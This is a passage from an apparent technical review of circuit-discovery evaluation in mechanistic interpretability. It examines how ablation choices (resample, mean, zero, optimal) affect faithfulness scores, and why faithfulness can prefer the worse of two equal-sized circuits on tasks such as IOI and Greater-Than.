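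Li and Janson also report that searching with optimal ablation finds smaller circuits with lower loss than searching with earlier ablation methods. Optimal ablation's poor CMD in *MIB* doesn't contradict this, because Mueller and colleagues used optimal ablation to find circuits but tested them with corrupted prompts. They also fixed the ablation constants before the search, whereas Li and Janson learn the constants and the circuit together.

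But the least damaging constant can hide part of a mechanism. As with resample ablation, a component that sends the same signal on every prompt appears to contribute nothing. Testing a whole circuit also requires fitting a constant to the task for each ablated part. Together, these constants might supply general information that the circuit would otherwise have to compute, such as that a name comes next.

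### What a common test leaves open

A fixed test lets us attribute a difference in scores to the search methods. If two methods in *MIB* get very different scores on the same task and model, we know that neither benefited from easier prompts, a more lenient ablation or a larger circuit. We could not rule out these advantages in most earlier comparisons between separate studies.

A benchmark's results still depend on which test its designers choose. For IOI, *MIB* includes eight kinds of corrupted prompt. One leaves neither name as the right answer, another reverses the answer, and a third replaces both names throughout. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For instance, when the alternative answer is a random name, the model has to prefer the right name to one that isn't in the sentence, instead of choosing between the two names that are.

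A leaderboard based on one corruption can't show whether that corruption matches what a researcher wants to explain. The EAP results suggest that the choice of corruption can also affect how methods rank. Scoring every submission under a second ablation would show which rankings depend on that choice, and researchers wouldn't need to submit new circuits.

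## When faithfulness prefers the worse of two equal-sized circuits

Besides ranking search methods, researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, assuming that the better circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by checking whether, in pairs of equal-sized circuits, the more faithful one also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. In a sizeable minority of pairs it didn't, and under zero ablation, choosing by faithfulness was sometimes no better than chance.

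### Two scores for one circuit

The first score is validation faithfulness, which uses 100 prompts:

**F = −(average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's)**

The minus sign makes higher scores better, and a perfect match scores 0. Geng and colleagues computed F separately under resample, mean and zero ablation.

The second score, Q, is the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. The exception is Greater-Than, where the circuit only has to give an end year later than the start year. Q uses 100 other prompts and always uses resample ablation, with signals from three different prompts, called donors, for each test prompt.

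A pair is misranked if one circuit has the higher F and the other has the higher Q. The loss is the difference in Q, in percentage points. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, since a smaller circuit may preserve less behaviour just because it has fewer parts.

The two scores can conflict even on the same prompt under the same ablation. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives "Mary" 45% and "John" 55%, and another gives "Mary" 95% and "John" 5%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of only 0.02 but gives the wrong answer, while the second gives the right answer but has a KL divergence of 0.69. F therefore ranks the first circuit higher, and Q ranks the second higher. Neither score contains an error, so some misranking just reflects the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers.

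### Scrambling known circuits

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search method. They started from the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and from an eight-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict the letters of acronyms. They added ten models from InterpBench, the collection of small transformers trained to contain a known circuit. They then swapped some of each circuit's edges (or heads, for acronyms) for others from outside the circuit, and did this 30 times for each number of swaps.

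These edits also show how behaviour changes with overlap. If a fraction r of a circuit's edges is swapped, its IoU with the original is (1 − r)/(1 + r). The table gives this IoU and the average Q of the edited circuits.

| Edges swapped | IoU with the original | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 66.2% | 78.5% |
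| 50% | 0.33 | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 0.14 | 47.7% | 53.7% |

When edges were swapped at random, circuits that overlapped less with a working circuit behaved worse on average, because random swaps mostly replace useful edges with useless ones. A search method can replace an edge with another that does the same job, so its circuits can overlap less without necessarily behaving worse.

The next table shows how often F misranked two edited circuits, with the average loss in brackets.

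| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Ranking circuits at random would misrank about half of the pairs, so F did slightly worse than chance on Greater-Than under zero ablation. Q and the circuits are the same in all three columns, so the difference can only come from the ablation used for F.

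The size of the effect also depends on using KL divergence as the score. With the logit difference instead, misranking on Greater-Than under zero ablation falls from 53.4% to 24.6%, but on IOI it rises from 19.5% to 78.7%. Geng and colleagues used the raw logit difference, which keeps rising when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. Some of the misrankings may therefore occur because circuits that overshoot the model get higher scores.

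The InterpBench results call for similar caution. InterpBench defines its circuits by nodes, so Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each node, as in source-level evaluation. This expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. Many of the added edges may do little, and swapping one edge in that circuit left its average Q at 99.9%.

### Circuits from four search methods

In practice, researchers choose among circuits that a search method has found. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing, each with 30 random seeds per task. They cut every circuit to the size of the known one. Under resample ablation, F misranked the following shares of pairs on the four pretrained-model tasks:

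- 13.2% for Subnetwork Probing
- 15.9% for EAP
- 20.6% for ACDC
- 24.4% for EAP-IG

These rates are higher than those for the scrambled circuits, but the losses are smaller, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 points. This is probably because circuits found by the same method resemble one another. For example, EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than had an average Q of 99.7%, the same as the hand-found circuit's, so they differed little.

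F also sometimes ranked a circuit found by search above the hand-found one. On IOI, 23 of 30 EAP-IG circuits had a higher F than the circuit of Wang and colleagues but a lower Q. The EAP-IG circuits had an average Q of 98.1%, against 99.0% for the hand-found one, so most of these comparisons were again between good circuits. The Docstring circuits were much worse. The hand-found circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, and each method's circuits averaged between 28% and 37%, so misranking two of them is weak evidence about whether F can identify a good explanation.

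### One answer in 300

On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 test prompts and three donors give 300 answers per circuit. A loss of 0.33 points is therefore a single answer. Geng and colleagues set no minimum loss when they counted misrankings, so many of their cases may be chance differences between equally good circuits.

The table covers pairs from the four pretrained-model tasks. The third column, calculated from their counts, leaves out pairs with equal Q, which can't be misranked.

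| Circuits and ablation | Misranked pairs | Share of pairs with unequal Q | Median loss | Losses of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled, resample | 2,879 | 6% | 1.00 | 333 |
| Scrambled, mean | 7,824 | 16% | 3.00 | 2,968 |
| Scrambled, zero | 16,234 | 34% | 14.11 | 10,607 |
| Search results, resample | 959 | 21% | 0.67 | 36 |
| Search results, mean | 1,467 | 33% | 1.00 | 136 |
| Search results, zero | 2,192 | 49% | 1.67 | 506 |

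Under resample ablation, the median loss is three answers in 300 for scrambled circuits and two for search results. Suppose two circuits disagree on five answers, and one of them matches the model on four. It leads by three answers, or 1 percentage point. If the circuits were equally good and the five answers were independent, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that one circuit would lead by at least three answers. The real answers are not fully independent, because each prompt supplies three of them.

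A fresh set of test prompts could therefore reverse many of these rankings. F and Q are also computed on different prompts, so some pairs would be misranked even if both scores measured the same thing. Computing Q on the validation prompts too, and counting the pairs whose order changes between the two prompt sets, would show how much misranking to expect from sampling alone.

Sampling noise can't explain the large losses so easily. Even under resample ablation, choosing by F lost at least 5 points, or 15 answers in 300, in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of scrambled circuits. Such losses were rare, since F correctly ranked 94% of the scrambled pairs with unequal Q. For search results, only 36 of 959 misrankings lost that much. Someone using F under resample ablation to choose between two circuits from the same method would sometimes choose the worse one but would seldom lose much.

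Under zero ablation, F misranked 49% of the pairs of search results with unequal Q, about the same as chance. Among scrambled circuits, it did better than chance overall, but in about two thirds of its mistakes, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by at least 5 points.

### How an ablation changes the circuit it tests

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. A test ablates only the signals outside a circuit, but the parts inside it normally receive some of those signals, so they no longer compute what they do in the full model. A circuit might then score well because its parts work well with the replacement signals, whether or not those parts matter most in normal operation.

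This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a strong head adds 3 to the right answer's lead, but only while it receives a constant signal from an MLP block, and a weak head adds 1 without needing that signal. One circuit contains the strong head and another of the same size contains the weak head, but neither contains the edge that carries the signal.

| | Strong-head circuit | Weak-head circuit | Full model |
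|---|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +1 | +4 |

Resample ablation preserves the constant, which is the same on every prompt, so the strong-head circuit comes closer to the full model. Zero ablation removes the constant and disables the strong head, so the weak-head circuit comes closer.

Li and Janson found evidence that spoofing, the damage from false information an ablation inserts, also affects how circuits rank. Under optimal ablation, which inserts the least harmful constants, the best circuits they found had a loss only 29% lower than that of an equally large hand-found circuit on IOI, and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-found circuit's on IOI, and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. The hand-found circuits therefore look much closer to the best for their size under optimal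 ablation than under the others.

Combining signals from real prompts can also produce an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states of a model lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates pathways the model doesn't normally use. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim a researcher wants to test.

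### Putting the original signals back

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues restored some of the ablated signals and checked whether F then favoured the circuit with the higher Q. They selected 100 pairs that F had misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. Half the pairs came from pretrained models and half from InterpBench. F had misranked half of them under resample ablation, and a quarter each under mean and zero ablation.

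For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the full model on the prompt and store its signals.
2. Take the edges that at least one of the two circuits leaves out, and group them by the node they lead into.
3. Pick 80% of the groups at random. Wherever a circuit leaves out one of their edges, give that edge its original signal.
4. Compute F for both circuits again on the validation prompts. Repeat with new random picks until there have been ten attempts.
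5. Do the same with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, picking from within the first set that worked at the previous level, or from all the groups if none did.
6. Check every successful set on the test prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resample ablation, at least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts.

| Share of groups restored | Cases reversed on both sets of prompts |
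|---|---|
| 80% | 92 |
| 40% | 87 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 5% | 60 |

The results at 80% are the easiest to achieve. If every missing signal were restored, both circuits would behave exactly like the full model. With most signals restored, both come close to doing so, and a small change may decide which ranks higher. The results at 5% are more interesting, because the typical successful set restored only the 17 edges into a single node.

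Small restorations worked less well for the IOI circuits found with EAP-IG. None of the eight cases was reversed at the 5% level, four were reversed only at 80%, and one was never reversed.

### The missing control

Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, which makes 96 out of 100 less impressive. If a random restoration had a 5% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, 50 independent attempts would reverse it at least once 92% of the time. The real attempts aren't independent, since most of them pick from within a set that has already worked, but the calculation shows how easily a long search can succeed.

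Checking each restoration on the test prompts rules out those that fit only the validation prompts, but it doesn't show how often the same search would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues state that they ran no matched random controls, and they report no restorations for correctly ranked pairs in their appendices. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs with similar gaps in F and Q, looking for restorations that make F rank the worse circuit higher. If this search succeeded nearly as often, the 96 reversals would show only that rankings are easy to change.

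Geng and colleagues also didn't measure Q again after restoring the signals. They still treated the originally better circuit as better, although restoring the signals changes what both circuits output. They acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that a circuit wouldn't compute on its own. For instance, a signal restored on an edge into the output node could deliver the answer directly.

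The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on a few signals from outside both circuits, since only those signals changed. It is weaker evidence that context distortion explains why these rankings were wrong, because correct rankings may depend on such signals just as much.

In a separate test, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) found little sign that interventions in ordinary models work through abnormal activity. They swapped part of a model's internal state between prompts. When a swap changed the answer as intended, they forced the activity of later neurons back into its range on normal prompts and checked whether the new answer remained. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on activity outside that range. In one agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but that test barred the swap from using the directions that normally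 carry the answer.

This doesn't rule out context distortion in circuit tests. Liu and Chen changed the model's state at one place, while a circuit test may replace thousands of signals at once. Their method is also unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, as in the circle example.

### Better behaviour under which ablation?

Q is itself an ablation score, measured under resample ablation. When F under zero ablation misranks two circuits, zero ablation and resample ablation rank them differently, and calling one circuit worse assumes that the resample ranking is right. In the example with two heads, the weak-head circuit is the better one if a circuit has to work without the constant signal. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, the high misranking rates might have appeared for F under resample ablation instead.

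There is good reason to trust resample ablation on the InterpBench models, because Gupta and colleagues trained them by replacing values with those from other inputs, and the known circuits reach a Q of 97–100%. There is no such guarantee for pretrained models. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching made good scores much easier to get than mean ablation did, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. This raises doubt about using replacement values from other prompts at all.

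Other recent results show that a circuit's score under one intervention can be a poor predictor of its score under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found and tested circuits using signals from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, some of its Docstring circuits scored 0.00, while one in another model scored 0.92. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared faithfulness with the performance a model retains after pruning, a practical criterion from outside circuit research, and found a positive correlation on some tasks and a negative one on others.

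Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results therefore show how well circuits reproduce behaviour, but the circuit with the higher Q isn't necessarily the better explanation.

The losses under zero ablation still matter despite these objections, because they are far too large to be noise and the circuits that scored higher were badly scrambled. On Greater-Than, 20 of the 30 circuits with 75% of their edges swapped had a higher F under zero ablation than the hand-found circuit. Under resample ablation, the hand-found circuit gave a valid end year 99.7% of the time, while circuits with the same share of edges swapped averaged 54%. In one InterpBench model, all 30 circuits with 75% of their edges swapped had a higher F than the known circuit, although their Q averaged 11%, compared with 99.9% for the known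 circuit.

Zero ablation probably damages both circuits so badly that their KL divergences no longer reflect what either one does. It is hard to think of a definition of the task under which a random scramble explains the model better than a circuit that Gupta and colleagues trained it to contain. Checking which answers the circuits give under zero ablation would test this explanation. Until someone does, a higher F under zero ablation is poor evidence that one circuit describes the model better than another of the same size.
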